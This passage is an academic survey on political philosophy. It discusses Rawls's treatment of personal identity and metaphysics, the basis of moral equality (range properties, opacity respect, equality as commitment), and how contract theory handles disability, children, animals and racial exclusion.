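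Rawls's claim about connectedness also creates a problem for his case against utilitarianism, as Scheffler argued in "Moral Independence and the Original Position" (1979). A representative behind the veil of ignorance has to choose principles for one of the towns. If she knew that the person she represents has plans stretching over decades, she would want principles that protect a whole life. But if people have such plans only where their society encourages them, she cannot know before choosing whether that person will have them. *Rawls's Instrumentalism* similarly argues that if the representatives choose on the basis of long-term interests, their choice shows only that people with one kind of personal identity would choose a society that protects it.

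Rawls later answered by stipulating that citizens have higher-order interests in exercising the two moral powers. This stipulation is part of a normative conception of the person, so he still needs no theory of identity. But he can no longer accuse utilitarians of overlooking a fact about persons that everyone has to accept.

The American philosopher Adrian Piper found a further problem. In *Personal Continuity and Instrumental Rationality in Rawls' Theory of Justice*, Piper (1987) notes that many critics treat the representatives as continuing persons, who enter the original position with a past and later return to their place in society. Some passages in *A Theory of Justice* suggest this reading, which makes personal identity matter a great deal. Once the veil lifts, a representative may discover that he is a landowner who lives off bonded labour, and that the principles he chose will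 destroy the life he cares about. Since he cares only about his own interests, he might have done better to refuse any agreement and take his chances with society as it was.

If the representatives are not continuing persons, Piper thinks Rawls is right to call personal identity irrelevant. But then nobody is making a prudent choice about their own future, and Rawls has to justify the principles by reflective equilibrium instead. Rawls later described the representatives as artificial figures, and Piper offers her argument as a rationale for such revisions. So the 1975 thesis is easiest to defend if the original position is a way of organizing moral convictions rather than a prudent bargain.

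### Parfit's part in Rawls's change of mind

In the introduction to *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says that Scheffler's short 1979 paper influenced how his views developed. This has puzzled readers, because the paper is about personal identity, while the book is mainly about how people with different religions and philosophies can share a society.

Weithman (2010), in *Why Political Liberalism?*, attributes the change to a failure in Rawls's account of stability. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wanted to show that citizens of a just society would remain committed to justice without a powerful sovereign or a dominant ideology to keep them in line. Without that commitment, each might be tempted to cheat while relying on others to comply. Rawls argued partly that citizens' desire to express their nature as free and equal beings would lead them to put justice before their other aims.

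According to Leite and Carvalho's summary of Weithman, this answer assumes that citizens have an interest in unifying their plans over a whole life. A citizen who shares Parfit's view of persons may have no such interest. If she expects to be only loosely connected to the person she will be at seventy, she may not see why one lifelong commitment should govern everything she does now. Just institutions might encourage her to think otherwise, but they would also leave her free to agree with Parfit. Rawls was therefore relying on a shared view of the self that free institutions were likely to undermine.

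Rawls's statements fit this explanation but don't fully confirm it. A review of Samuel Freeman's *Justice and the Social Contract* quotes Rawls as saying that he was trying to resolve "a serious problem internal to justice as fairness", because his account of stability was inconsistent with the rest of the view. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* reports that Rawls admitted his first book had presented a comprehensive, or partly comprehensive, doctrine, meaning one that extends beyond politics to how people should live. Neither statement mentions personal identity, and Rawls could have seen the problem by thinking about any of the many religious and moral disagreements in free societies.

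Other evidence suggests that Rawls was thinking about personal identity. Piper first wrote her paper for his graduate seminar in 1976. In the 1985 article, just after a reference to *Reasons and Persons*, Rawls says that philosophers will surely continue to differ about personal identity, so a political conception of justice should avoid the problem as far as possible. Scheffler returned to the question in *Moral Independence Revisited* (2023), drawing on Rawls's lectures and their correspondence to explain what concerned Rawls in those years. Parfit's challenge probably helped change Rawls's mind by giving him a clear example of a disagreement that just institutions would not end. There is less reason to think it was the main cause.

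### The method of avoidance

In 1985 Rawls proposed to "apply the principle of toleration to philosophy itself". After the religious wars that followed the Reformation, Europeans gradually learned to live under common laws without agreeing about God. Rawls thinks citizens should treat disputes about the nature of the self in the same way. Though he does not regard these disputes as unanswerable, he thinks they matter too much for people to give up their views, and that only a state willing to restrict basic liberties could produce public agreement about them.

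This method of avoidance, as he calls it, depends on Rawls's view that people justify institutions to others who disagree with them, and so have to start from premises that those others accept. A valid argument from true premises is not enough. Suppose a minister defends a pension rule based on lifetime earnings by saying that each person has an immaterial soul that stays the same from birth to death. Even if she is right, materialists have no reason to accept the rule on that ground. If she says instead that citizens cooperate over a whole life and can be expected to plan for old age, both materialists and believers in the soul can consider her argument.

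Rawls hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same conception of justice for their own reasons. He gives the example of a society with three groups. One has a religious faith that requires toleration, another follows a liberal philosophy like Kant's or John Stuart Mill's, and the third thinks that political values normally outweigh others without needing further support. He thinks such a consensus would be more stable than a truce, because people who support justice only as a truce may stop doing so when the balance of power changes.

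Many philosophers doubt that anyone can avoid metaphysics in this way. Tampio, in *Metaphysics*, describes a pluralist view that every political theory expresses some metaphysical conception, and that people should therefore negotiate their metaphysical differences rather than suppress them. Rawls partly anticipated the objection in a footnote to the 1985 article.

Rawls notes that philosophers don't agree on what a metaphysical doctrine is. Paul Hoffman had suggested to him that it may already be a metaphysical thesis to say that a political conception of justice requires no particular metaphysical doctrine. Rawls adds that the everyday idea of persons as units of deliberation and responsibility may also involve metaphysical claims. He doesn't deny either point, but replies that no doctrine distinctive of one school appears among his premises, and that any metaphysical presuppositions of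 his may be too general to distinguish between the views of Descartes, Leibniz and Kant, or between realism, idealism and materialism.

Hoffman's point seems harmless, because someone can believe that justice needs no particular theory of persons without holding any such theory. The point about deliberation and responsibility is more serious, because people have to exist long enough to reach a decision and still exist afterward to take responsibility for it.

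### Which theories of persons the conception excludes

A believer in free and equal citizenship can plainly be a materialist or think that everyone has a soul. It is less clear that she can think the only selves are momentary ones, so that what people call a life is really a succession of selves, each lasting only an instant. Parfit thinks that persons exist and last for years, so he does not hold this view. But he comes closer to it than most philosophers when he doubts, in *Comments* (1986), that a benefit at one moment can compensate for a burden at another.

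Rawls's citizens cooperate over a complete life, reconsider their aims and adjust them to the income they expect. A momentary self can do none of this. If selves are momentary, the self who makes the last payment on a twenty-five-year mortgage is not the one who borrowed the money. Someone who believes in momentary selves could still support a law that treats the whole series as one debtor, because otherwise nobody would lend. She might even support all of Rawls's institutions on similar grounds. But she could not accept his reasons for them, because she thinks nobody exists long enough to revise a conception of the good.

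She might reply that the series as a whole is a person, just as a film made of still frames lasts for two hours. That would solve the problem, but she would no longer believe that only momentary selves exist. She would be a reductionist, and Rawls can accommodate reductionists. Leite and Carvalho imagine a woman, Maria, who thinks her memories, character and purposes will change so much that she will be only more or less the same Maria. She can still regard herself as the same citizen throughout, with the same rights and debts. They think that to accommodate reductionists, Rawls has to give up one of his arguments against utilitarianism.

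Someone else might believe that persons are parts of a social organism, as cells are parts of a body. A surgeon can remove healthy tissue to save a patient without wronging the tissue. If she concludes that people's claims similarly matter only when they serve society, her view is incompatible with free and equal citizenship. But she could believe in the organism without drawing that conclusion. She might think that no individual can exist or flourish apart from society and that society does best when its members are free.

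Rawls leaves room for someone who thinks that all her claims come from her duties to the organism. Those claims would still count as self-originating, like the convert's request for Saturdays off. She may therefore demand freedom of speech because she believes she has a duty to warn the nation of its faults. She can keep her theory of the organism as long as she grants the same freedom to a neighbour who recognizes no such duty and wants to publish comic verse. But if she thinks he may speak only when this benefits the nation, she rejects equal citizenship.

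A determinist who thinks nobody is ultimately responsible for anything is a harder case, because many philosophers take this position seriously. But when Rawls holds citizens responsible for their ends, he mainly assumes that they can adjust those ends. A determinist can agree, since people do plan cheaper holidays when their pay falls. He may still think it unfair for someone to go without because of a taste they could not help acquiring. His disagreement with Rawls would then be partly about what people owe to someone with expensive aims.

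Rawls therefore seems right in his footnote about the traditional schools of philosophy but a little too cautious about his own presuppositions. The belief that only momentary selves exist conflicts with his conception because of what it says about persons, whereas the theory of the social organism conflicts with his conception only when that theory includes a view about whose claims count. Justice as fairness requires persons who last long enough to make plans and can act on reasons. This is a metaphysical claim, but hardly any citizens deny it in their daily lives. Rawls asks people to avoid metaphysical disputes, not everything a philosopher might call metaphysics, so the claim causes little trouble for his political argument.

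### Rorty's stronger claim

The American philosopher Richard Rorty went further and argued that democracy needs no theory of the self. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001), he thought the traditional problems of metaphysics came from metaphors of mind and knowledge that people could give up. In "The Priority of Democracy to Philosophy" (1988), he praised Rawls for starting from the convictions and institutions of democratic societies instead of looking for foundations for them.

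Rorty allows that a philosopher of liberal democracy "may wish to develop a theory of the human Self", in a passage that *Richard Rorty in Retrospect* quotes. But he thinks she would be fitting the theory to institutions she already admires, not justifying them with it. The theory may express what democrats value about those institutions. If someone refuted it, they could replace it or do without one.

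Rawls asks citizens to leave disputes about the self out of the argument for basic institutions, but he allows that one side may be right and that the answer may matter a great deal. Rorty thinks citizens would be better off losing interest in such questions, so his position is unsuitable for the public role Rawls intends. A Catholic may believe that slavery is wrong because God gave everyone an immortal soul. She can join Rawls's overlapping consensus for that reason, but she would have to reject Rorty's claim that her reason is optional. A government that taught Rorty's view as the basis of its constitution would be taking sides in philosophy, just as it would if it taught hers.

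Rorty's claim about what supports democracy does not depend on his view of metaphysics. Most people probably become democrats through upbringing and experience, and few would give up elections if they lost an argument about the soul. It is harder to know what to say when a democracy treats some people badly and most of its citizens are content. Rorty later suggested, in "Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality" (1993), that stories such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* had done more for moral progress than theories of human nature, because they led readers to imagine themselves in other people's positions.

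This may be good history, but stories can also create sympathy for the wrong side. The film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) presented the Ku Klux Klan as heroes and moved many people. We can say that Harriet Beecher Stowe's readers learned something and that this film's audience was misled only if we believe that black Americans had the same standing as white ones. That belief is a normative conception of the person. It does not require a theory of the self, but it is more than a report of whom the public happens to feel sorry for.

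### Agreement and the people it leaves out

The American philosopher Jean Hampton questioned Rawls's method in *Should Political Philosophy be Done Without Metaphysics?* (1989). *Proof Rather Than Persuasion*, which defends her, takes her main point to be that public debate about metaphysics protects people from arguments of expediency. Citizens who look only for terms that enough of them can accept may settle on terms that marginalize some members of society. Having to argue about what is true as well makes those members harder to ignore.

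In Switzerland, for example, male voters rejected giving women the vote in federal elections by about two to one in 1959, and did not reverse the decision until 1971. The country was stable and prosperous throughout, with a long democratic tradition. Someone who had looked for the conception of the citizen implicit in Swiss institutions in 1959 might have described a free and equal man. An objector had to say that the voters were wrong about women, not just that agreement among voters could have been wider.

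Rawls has two replies. The agreement he seeks must be consistent with regarding citizens as free and equal, so he would not accept just any terms that keep the peace. And representatives who did not know the sex of the people they represented would hardly choose to deny women the vote. *Proof Rather Than Persuasion* rejects an appeal to the veil of ignorance, drawing on the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that philosophers who begin by describing an ideal society tend to leave out actual oppression and so fail to notice how it affects their own thinking. The veil protects only those whom the philosopher has already counted among the people represented, because the representatives will overlook anyone he has overlooked.

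Hampton's objection shows that agreement is not enough, but Rawls does not rely on agreement alone. In reflective equilibrium, a principle that people accept can count against their other beliefs. A Swiss man who thought taxpayers should have a say in how the government spends their money could see that his principle applied to his sister. This kind of criticism does not need a premise about the nature of the self.

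Metaphysical debate has not always protected vulnerable people, either. Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some human beings lack the capacity to deliberate and are slaves by nature. His theory gave slaveholders a more respectable argument than expediency. It seems more important that excluded people can challenge the reasons for excluding them, whatever those reasons are. Sometimes they must dispute a claim about human nature, as women did when opponents said they were unfit for politics. Rawls can allow this, because such claims are usually false by ordinary standards of evidence, and people can dispute them without agreeing about souls or personal identity.

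### Whether a theory of justice must claim to be true

In 1985, Rawls presented justice as fairness as a basis for informed and willing agreement, not as a true conception of justice. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz replied in "Facing Diversity: The Case of Epistemic Abstinence" (1990) that this is impossible, because recommending a theory of justice means recommending it as a sound account of what justice requires. Similarly, a doctor who took no position on whether a treatment would do any good would not really be recommending it.

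Raz considers the suggestion that citizens should accept Rawls's principles because those principles produce stability and social unity. He replies that Rawls must then make two ordinary truth claims, that stability and unity are worth having and that his principles achieve them. Without these claims, Rawls would have no reason to prefer his principles to any other set that people might agree on.

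Rawls can reply that he leaves the question of truth to citizens without denying that it has an answer. Each citizen may regard the principles as true because of a religion or a philosophy, and Rawls compares the principles to theorems on which these different views coincide. Similarly, a divorce mediator might propose that the parents share the school holidays equally. The father accepts because he believes in keeping promises and the mother because she thinks it best for the children, and the mediator doesn't need to say who has the better moral theory.

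The comparison also shows the limits of the reply. The mediator need not explain why fairness matters, but she must think her proposal is fair. Similarly, Rawls cannot claim only that people could agree on his principles. He wants cooperation based on mutual respect, and he objects to a state that imposes one doctrine by force. If a believer asked why she should respect people she thinks are in error instead of using the law to correct them, Rawls would have to give an answer he considers right.

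In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel argues that liberalism requires a higher-order impartiality, which applies to people's conflicting moral conceptions as well as their conflicting interests. He suggests that people may be justified in believing something without being justified in using state power on the basis of that belief. A man who has had an overwhelming religious experience may reasonably trust it, but he cannot show it to his neighbours, who may reasonably want more evidence before they live under laws based on it. This distinction explains why someone might refrain from appealing to the truth in politics while still believing that he knows it. But it is itself a moral claim about how people should treat one another, and Nagel has to assert that it is correct.

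Raz's objection therefore seems to succeed against a theory that makes no claim to truth, but it does not show that Rawls needs a metaphysics of persons. It requires him to say that people really do owe one another treatment as free and equal citizens, and that those who deny this are mistaken. A voter can be certain that her neighbour has as much right to vote as she does without having an opinion on whether he has a soul.

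## Which persons are equal, and who falls outside the conception

A voter who is certain that her neighbour has as much right to vote as she does probably also knows that the two of them are not equally wise or fair-minded. Rawls traces equal standing to the two moral powers, and he accepts that some people have these powers to a higher degree than others. He therefore seems committed to three claims that clash:

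1. People have equal standing because they have some capacity, such as the capacity for a sense of justice.
2. People have this capacity to different degrees.
3. Their standing is equal all the same.

Equal standing here means having the same basic rights as everyone else and having one's interests count as much as anyone's comparable interests. If a capacity gives people this standing, one would expect people with more of the capacity to have more standing. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, discusses this as the variations objection.

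One way out is to give up the third claim. The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that an individual's moral status rises with certain psychological capacities. *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang, 2024) criticizes this view. It explains why a person counts for more than a mouse, but it also seems to imply that a brilliant person counts for more than a dull one. Most philosophers find that unacceptable and have looked for the mistake in the other claims.

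### Rawls's circle

Rawls tries to keep all three claims. In *A Theory of Justice* he points out that all points inside a circle are equally inside it, however close they are to the edge. He calls being inside the circle a range property, meaning one that everything within a range has equally, even though what underlies it varies by degree. He thinks having the two moral powers to the required minimum is also a range property. Above that minimum, a finer sense of justice is a natural talent like any other and brings no extra basic rights.

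Suppose a test could combine the two powers into a score from 0 to 100, with full standing starting at 50, though Rawls proposes no such test or number. Lena scores 40, Omar 60 and Ruth 95. Omar and Ruth have exactly the same standing even though they are 35 points apart. Lena lacks full standing, although she is only 20 points below Omar.

The definition of a range property does not explain why. It guarantees that Omar and Ruth are equally above 50, but any line would create such an equality. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, imagines a morality that ranks beings by height and gives first-class status to everyone over six feet tall. But if height matters that much, someone seven feet tall should rank above someone who is six feet one. Arneson agrees with Rawls that the two moral powers are relevant to standing, but objects that Rawls neither gives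 a plausible reason to ignore differences above the line nor says where the line is.

Making the line vague does not help much. Even if everyone between 45 and 55 has an indeterminate status, so that nobody's rights depend on a single point, Lena and Omar are still on opposite sides, and the grey area still needs a reason to lie there and not between 70 and 80. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) also rejects the appeal to vagueness. It defends the view that crossing a threshold makes only a moderate difference, and that large differences in status depend on how far someone is from the line. On this view, Lena would rank somewhat below Omar, and a creature scoring 5 far below both. The paper concludes that there is no principled way to combine the equality of persons with their superiority over other animals. If distance below the line affects status, a defender of equality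 needs to explain why distance above it does not.

A better defence of the line appeals to its purpose. A driving test checks whether people can drive safely enough, and everyone who passes may use the same roads. A rally driver's extra skill gives him no right of way over a beginner. Rawls can similarly argue that fair cooperation needs people who can understand its terms and keep to them, which Omar can do. Rawls writes that the conception of justice determines which range property is suitable, so he does not expect to find the threshold by studying minds.

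This seems a good reason to ignore the 35-point difference between Omar and Ruth. It also fits an argument in *The problem of equal moral status*, which traces the puzzle to a premise that philosophers rarely state: if a valuable property calls for a certain response, the response must track every variation in the property. This premise isn't true in general. A promise to lend someone a ladder requires that they understand it, but the promise isn't more binding if they understand it exceptionally well.

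The same defence does much less to justify what happens to Lena. A woman who fails her driving test may not drive, but she may still cross the road, and drivers must still avoid hitting her. If Lena can't follow the evidence in a trial, that is a reason to keep her off juries, but not to think that her hunger or pain matters less than Omar's. Rawls partly allows for this, because he says that the two powers are sufficient for a claim to equal justice but leaves open whether they are necessary. He adds that withholding justice from people who seem to lack them would be unwise in practice because it would put just institutions at too much risk.

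### Properties without degrees

Others have given up the second claim and looked for a property that people either have or lack. Lipshitz defends this approach in a 2024 article against sceptics who say that equality can rest only on a property that could vary among humans but happens not to. It is hard to find an all-or-nothing property that also matters enough to support equality.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested that persons differ from other creatures in having second-order volitions, desires about which of their own desires should move them to act. For example, a smoker may want her wish to quit to prevail over her craving. Arneson responds by imagining two kinds of deer that differ only in that one kind, when in heat, is briefly revolted by its desire to graze and wills that desire to stop. These deer have a second-order volition, but nobody would call them persons because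 of it. Having such volitions seemed important because Frankfurt associated it with reflection and depth of character, which come in degrees.

Ebert, in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, tentatively proposes the capacity for conscious experience as the threshold for equality. That capacity matters a great deal, and the threshold would include Lena. It would also include large numbers of hens, so anyone who adopts it has to extend equality far beyond human beings or find a further reason to limit it.

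### Waldron's gap and Carter's refusal to look

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, offers the fullest defence of range properties in *One Another's Equals* (2017). He compares equal standing with being in Ohio. Columbus is in the middle of the state and Cincinnati is just across the river from Kentucky, but neither is more in Ohio than the other. He bases equal standing on a combination of reason, moral agency, personal autonomy and the ability to love. As Commonweal explains, he rejects the claim that equality requires a feature everyone has in exactly the same way, such as being made in God's image.

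Waldron tells Arneson that differences between people matter but look small beside the distance between people and other animals. The invented scores make this hard to believe. If a chimpanzee scored 5, Lena would be 35 points above it, the same as the supposedly negligible gap between Omar and Ruth. The scores may be unfair to Waldron, who would probably place nearly all adults close together, say between 90 and 95. With those scores, the argument works better for them but worse for Lena, who at 40 is much further from other people than they are from one another. Commonweal notes that Waldron acknowledges the difficulty his argument creates for the equality of profoundly disabled people.

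The political philosopher Ian Carter gives a different reason for ignoring the gap between Omar and Ruth. Once people have the minimum capacity for agency, he thinks, respect for their dignity requires others not to look inside them to measure how much of it they have. He calls this opacity respect. A polling clerk checks that Omar is on the register and does not ask how well he understands the budget. Even if the clerk could find out instantly and effortlessly, doing so would be insulting.

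On this view, Ruth's higher score is real, but the state should not act on it. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) replies to critics that one can have moral reasons to consider only the range property without denying the underlying differences. He thinks a person's status is partly a social construction, and that a society ought to make it depend on being above the minimum and not directly on anyone's score.

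But people often assess one another. A teacher marks essays, and a court may have to decide whether an old man can still manage his money. The philosopher Christopher Nathan raised such cases against Carter, because a duty of opacity that binds everyone seems to forbid these normal assessments. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) distinguishes two ways to limit the duty, either of which would let the teacher mark essays. The duty might apply only between the state and its citizens. Alternatively, individuals might have to treat one another as opaque only in their most basic capacities as agents, while the state has to do so for some other capacities too.

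Lena's case is harder for Carter. He thinks people owe opacity only to those above the minimum, so somebody has to measure Lena's abilities to find out that she falls below it. If being measured is degrading, it may well degrade her too, since a person can be humiliated without being able to do much abstract reasoning. Carter could reply that officials should presume everyone is above the minimum unless there is overwhelming evidence that they are not. That would protect many people whom officials might misjudge, but not those who clearly fall below the minimum.

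Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, thinks the range strategy must fail because its defenders confuse two different ways of defining an all-or-nothing property in terms of one that varies. In a later essay, Arneson finds all the available positions bad, including the rejection of equality. He still sees a practical use for believing in equality, because people tend to exaggerate their own abilities and underrate other people's, and a habit of treating everyone as an equal limits that tendency.

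### Equality as a commitment

In *Unconditional Equals* (2021), the British political theorist Anne Phillips argues that equality does not depend on any capacity and that looking for one does harm. Philosophers have proposed reason, dignity and moral character as grounds for equality, and people with power have used each to declare women, the poor or colonized peoples unfit for it. Phillips told Pearson in *Equality has Always Been Conditional on Being a Particular Kind of Human* that even an innocent-looking reason such as "they have dignity" imposes a condition. For Phillips, equality is a claim people make on those who deny it and a commitment to treat all human beings as equals.

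The commitment has a history, and people have fought for it, so Phillips does not mean that it is a whim. Her model is a speech of 1852 in which Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, declined to argue that slaves were human beings or that human beings were entitled to liberty. Offering a proof would have conceded that there was room for doubt. On Phillips's view, Lena, Omar and Ruth are all equals from the start, and nobody needs to test them.

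*Constructing moral equality* similarly treats moral equality as a social construction and a political achievement. In *Basic Equality* (2024), Paul Sagar argues that the idea of a shared human essence is a useful fiction, because societies whose members live by it are less cruel and unjust. Gilabert (2024), reviewing the book, objects that on Sagar's view people would stop being equals if everybody stopped treating them as equals. Most people who believe in equality think instead that those who refuse to treat others as equals are getting something wrong.

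The objection also applies to Phillips's claim that people bring equality into existence. In 1852 American law did not treat slaves as equals, and most white Americans had made no commitment to do so. If equality existed only where people had enacted it, Douglass's opponents had not overlooked anything. But his speech makes sense only if they were already wrong. Phillips can avoid the objection by dropping the claim that people create equality and still hold that it needs no further justification. Similarly, someone may be sure that torturing a child for fun is wrong without deriving this from anything else.

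Rogers (2026) raised two more objections in a talk at a philosophy conference in July. The first is that defending equality by pointing to the evils of denying it makes the defence depend on those evils following, and a mild hierarchy based on merit might avoid them. The second is that the commitment to equality is too vague for people to know what they have committed themselves to. Phillips does say that treating people as equals is compatible with disliking them, thinking them wicked, or reserving places for members of disadvantaged groups, and that it rules out regarding anyone as beneath consideration. This leaves a good deal open, but so does Rawls's claim that persons are free and equal, until he adds the original position.

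Rogers also rejects range properties and proposes basing equality on the badness of social alienation. That would give Lena a strong claim, as long as she can feel shut out. Waldron (2024), in *Basic and Relational Equality*, argues that any ideal of relating to others as equals still depends on basic equality. We do have to know whom to include before we can say that they are being left out.

Phillips includes every human being, and thinks common sense can pick them out. She admits that she worries about a tension in drawing a line around human beings while refusing to say what makes the line important. Being human is also a property, though one that Lena has as fully as Ruth. Arneson doubts that being human matters in itself. If visitors from another planet looked like green slime but could reason and make plans, it would be wrong to deny them respect because they belonged to another species.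 Phillips need not deny this. Her commitment is about how human beings should treat one another, and they could make a further commitment to the visitors.

### Disability and the postponed question

Rawls postpones the question of what claims someone in Lena's position has, without denying that they have any. He assumes that all citizens can cooperate fully over a whole life so that he can focus on what he takes to be the fundamental problem, finding fair terms among such citizens. He leaves ordinary illness and accidents to a later stage, when legislators know how common they are and what treatment costs. In *Political Liberalism* he says he would like to extend the theory to harder cases, but he doubts that it can resolve all of them.

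The American philosophers Eva Feder Kittay and Martha Nussbaum think that Rawls's principles would have to change if he included the people he leaves out. If they are right, leaving these people out is different from ignoring friction in physics. A physicist can ignore friction while finding the laws of motion and bring it back afterwards because friction does not change those laws.

Kittay writes in *Love's Labor* (1999) partly as the mother of Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and needs help with almost everything. She argues that dependency is a normal part of human life, because everyone begins life dependent and most people become dependent again through illness or age. Dependent people need carers, who must often put another person's needs before their own. Carers also tend to depend on others for money, so they don't compete on equal terms with people who have nobody to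 look after. A theory designed for independent adults therefore fails the carer as well as the person she cares for, even if the carer has both moral powers.

Suppose two sisters could each earn 30,000 a year for a forty-hour week. One spends twenty-five of those hours caring for their disabled brother and the other fifteen in a paid job, so she earns 11,250. Rawls's measure shows her low income. But Rawls later suggested counting leisure as a primary good, so that people who prefer surfing to working could not claim public support. Someone who applied this crudely, treating every hour outside paid work as leisure, would credit her with twenty-five hours of leisure a week.

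Kittay proposes adding care to the list of primary goods and adopting a principle she calls *doulia*, which requires a society to support those who care for others. The name comes from the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Rawls could accept much of this. His representatives know that everybody starts life as an infant and that anyone may have a sick parent, so they have good reason to want care available and carers protected. Sesha's own claims are harder for him to accommodate, because the representatives act only for people with the two powers. Kittay would ground Sesha's equality in a relationship. Nobody survives infancy without care, and everyone is some mother's child, which, like being human, does not come in degrees.

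Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theories treat who designs the principles and whom they are for as one question. Only people who can reason about principles can design them, but it doesn't follow that only they have claims. She starts instead from a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, and ties to other people, and holds that justice entitles each person to a threshold level of every one. She thinks human beings have dignity as needy animals, not only as reasoners. On this view, Lena's claim does not depend on whether anyone else gains by cooperating with her.

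Nussbaum also uses a threshold, but falling below it makes Lena's claims on others more urgent, whereas if she falls below Rawls's, the argument for her equal claims no longer covers her. Some people will never reach Nussbaum's threshold for every capability, whatever anyone does. She says society should bring them as close as possible, with guardians to exercise some of their rights, but she says less about how far society should go. A treatment that cost a million and improved Lena's health very slightly would compete for money with schools and hospitals for everyone else, and the list of capabilities doesn't settle how to choose between them.

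Some contractualists reply by appealing to trustees. Scanlon suggested in *What We Owe to Each Other* that a trustee might object to a principle on behalf of a being who cannot object for itself. The original position already has representatives, and one who can speak for an unknown convert or atheist could presumably speak for Lena. Rawls would only have to thicken the veil of ignorance so that representatives did not know whether the people they represented had the two moral powers. The representatives would then want protection for people without those powers.

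The difference principle would become very demanding, however. If the worst-off citizens were so severely disabled that large sums helped them only a little, the principle would require society to keep spending on them until nothing more could help. In 2007, Cynthia Stark proposed avoiding this by keeping Rawls's assumption of full cooperation while the representatives choose the principles, then dropping it when they design a constitution and set a guaranteed minimum. This is a sensible way to limit spending, but it gives Lena a minimum without including her among the people for whom the principles were chosen.

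A trustee cannot settle who should have a trustee. Nobody would appoint one for a gatepost, because nothing is good or bad for it. Lena has a trustee because her life can go well or badly, so her claim comes from her interests rather than from the two moral powers.

Others widen the idea of cooperation. Christie Hartley has argued that many people with cognitive disabilities contribute to society by taking part in relationships. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis have argued that contract theory should start from building trust instead of bargaining. Lena may work mornings in a café and be the person who keeps her family on speaking terms, so it would be a mistake to say that she contributes nothing. But the argument is less convincing for somebody who can barely respond to others, and it would be strange if a person's claim to be fed depended on whether other people benefited from her company.

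Contractualists can probably bring disabled people into the theory by one of these routes. The trustee proposal does so, but it changes what the two powers are for. They would no longer explain who counts, only who can hold certain offices and bear certain duties.

### Children and animals

A newborn baby would score 0 on the invented test. Rawls includes her by saying that the potential for the two moral powers is enough. She has the full protection of justice from birth, and her parents or guardians exercise her rights for her. He thinks this matches people's firm judgments and suits the original position, which is meant to keep accidents of circumstance from affecting the choice of principles.

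A potential capacity does not usually bring the rights of an actual one. A promising medical student, for example, may not perform surgery. One could answer that a baby's rights differ from a surgeon's licence, because a baby gets only protection and an upbringing, not the vote. That seems right, but the baby's need for milk and affection would explain the protection just as well as her potential would.

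Basing equality on potential also causes trouble when a child lacks that potential. A boy with an incurable disease who will die at three will never have a sense of justice, yet hardly anyone concludes that his standing is lower than his sister's. Rawls might answer that the disease is bad luck. He says that only "scattered individuals" lack the capacity, because of social injustice or "fortuitous contingencies" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism*, 2025). But a genetic condition like Lena's is also a fortuitous contingency. If bad luck does not reduce the boy's standing, it should not reduce hers, and Rawls would have less reason to treat severe disability as a separate problem.

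Waldron similarly describes profoundly disabled people as having a human potential that they have tragically not fulfilled. The philosopher Rekha Nath replied with an example in which parents make their severely disabled daughter sleep with the family dogs, in clean and comfortable conditions, while her brothers and sisters have a bedroom. Most people would be appalled. Nath thinks this is because the parents are treating the girl as if she were not one of the family's children, though she was born to human parents into a human community, rather than because she might have been like her siblings. The example is also awkward for anyone who relies only on interests, since the girl may be warm and content.

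Animals have interests but no moral powers. Jeremy Bentham observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, so some animals would pass any test of reasoning that every human being could pass. The philosopher Peter Singer concludes that comparable interests should count equally whoever has them. Arneson points out that if a policy had to cause toothache in either a child or a rat, and the rat's would be slightly worse, Singer's principle would presumably spare the rat. Singer can still give priority to many human interests, because humans have capacities that rats lack, such as a child's ability to learn arithmetic. But that argument may bring back inequality between humans, since a genius may have richer interests than other people.

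Rawls thinks cruelty to animals is wrong and that people owe animals compassion and humanity, but he places these duties outside the theory of justice. Nussbaum holds that animals have claims of justice to live the kind of life that suits their species, though these claims do not include a right to vote. A legislature that treats the suffering of pigs as a matter of compassion can weigh it against cheap pork, whereas a claim of justice would be much harder to set aside.

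### Mills on persons and subpersons

Lena, the baby and the pig are outside Rawls's central case because of what they can or cannot do. But for most of modern history, people with every ability his theory requires were also excluded from the class of equals. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), the Jamaican philosopher Charles Mills argued that this exclusion was deliberate. European philosophers described the social contract as an agreement among all men, but on his account it was in practice an agreement among white men to recognize one another as persons and to treat everyone else as subpersons.

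A subperson, in Mills's sense, is neither a person nor a thing. Slave codes in the American South punished slaves for theft and rebellion, and so held them responsible for their actions as no one would hold a thing responsible, but denied that they had claims of their own. Owners believed that slaves understood enough to obey and be blamed, but too little to be owed anything.

Mills's most controversial example is Kant, who taught that every rational being is an end in itself. Kant also ranked the races, and in a work of 1764 he dismissed a black carpenter's remark because the man was black. Many readers treat this as a lapse, a failure to apply his own theory. Mills thinks it more likely that Kant did not regard Africans and Native Americans as full persons, and so saw no inconsistency. Pauline Kleingeld has argued that Kant dropped his racial hierarchy in the 1790s, which would mean he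 eventually saw a conflict. Kant was not unusual in combining equality with hierarchy. According to Progressive Geographies' *Teresa M. Bejan, First Among Equals* (2026), influential traditions since antiquity have held that all humans are fundamentally equal, and these claims coexisted easily with slavery and rigid ranks.

This history may count against the conception of persons as free and equal, or only against the people who applied it. To tell which, we can ask who would still be excluded if everyone corrected their factual mistakes and applied the conception impartially. When registrars in the American South failed black teachers on literacy tests and passed white men who could barely read, an impartial marker would have corrected the results. Rousseau attributed the inequality between rich and poor to social institutions, but the inequality between men and women to nature. Mary Wollstonecraft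 replied in 1792, largely with his own kind of argument, that upbringing had produced the differences he took to be natural. In both cases people had misapplied the conception, and it helped critics expose the mistake.

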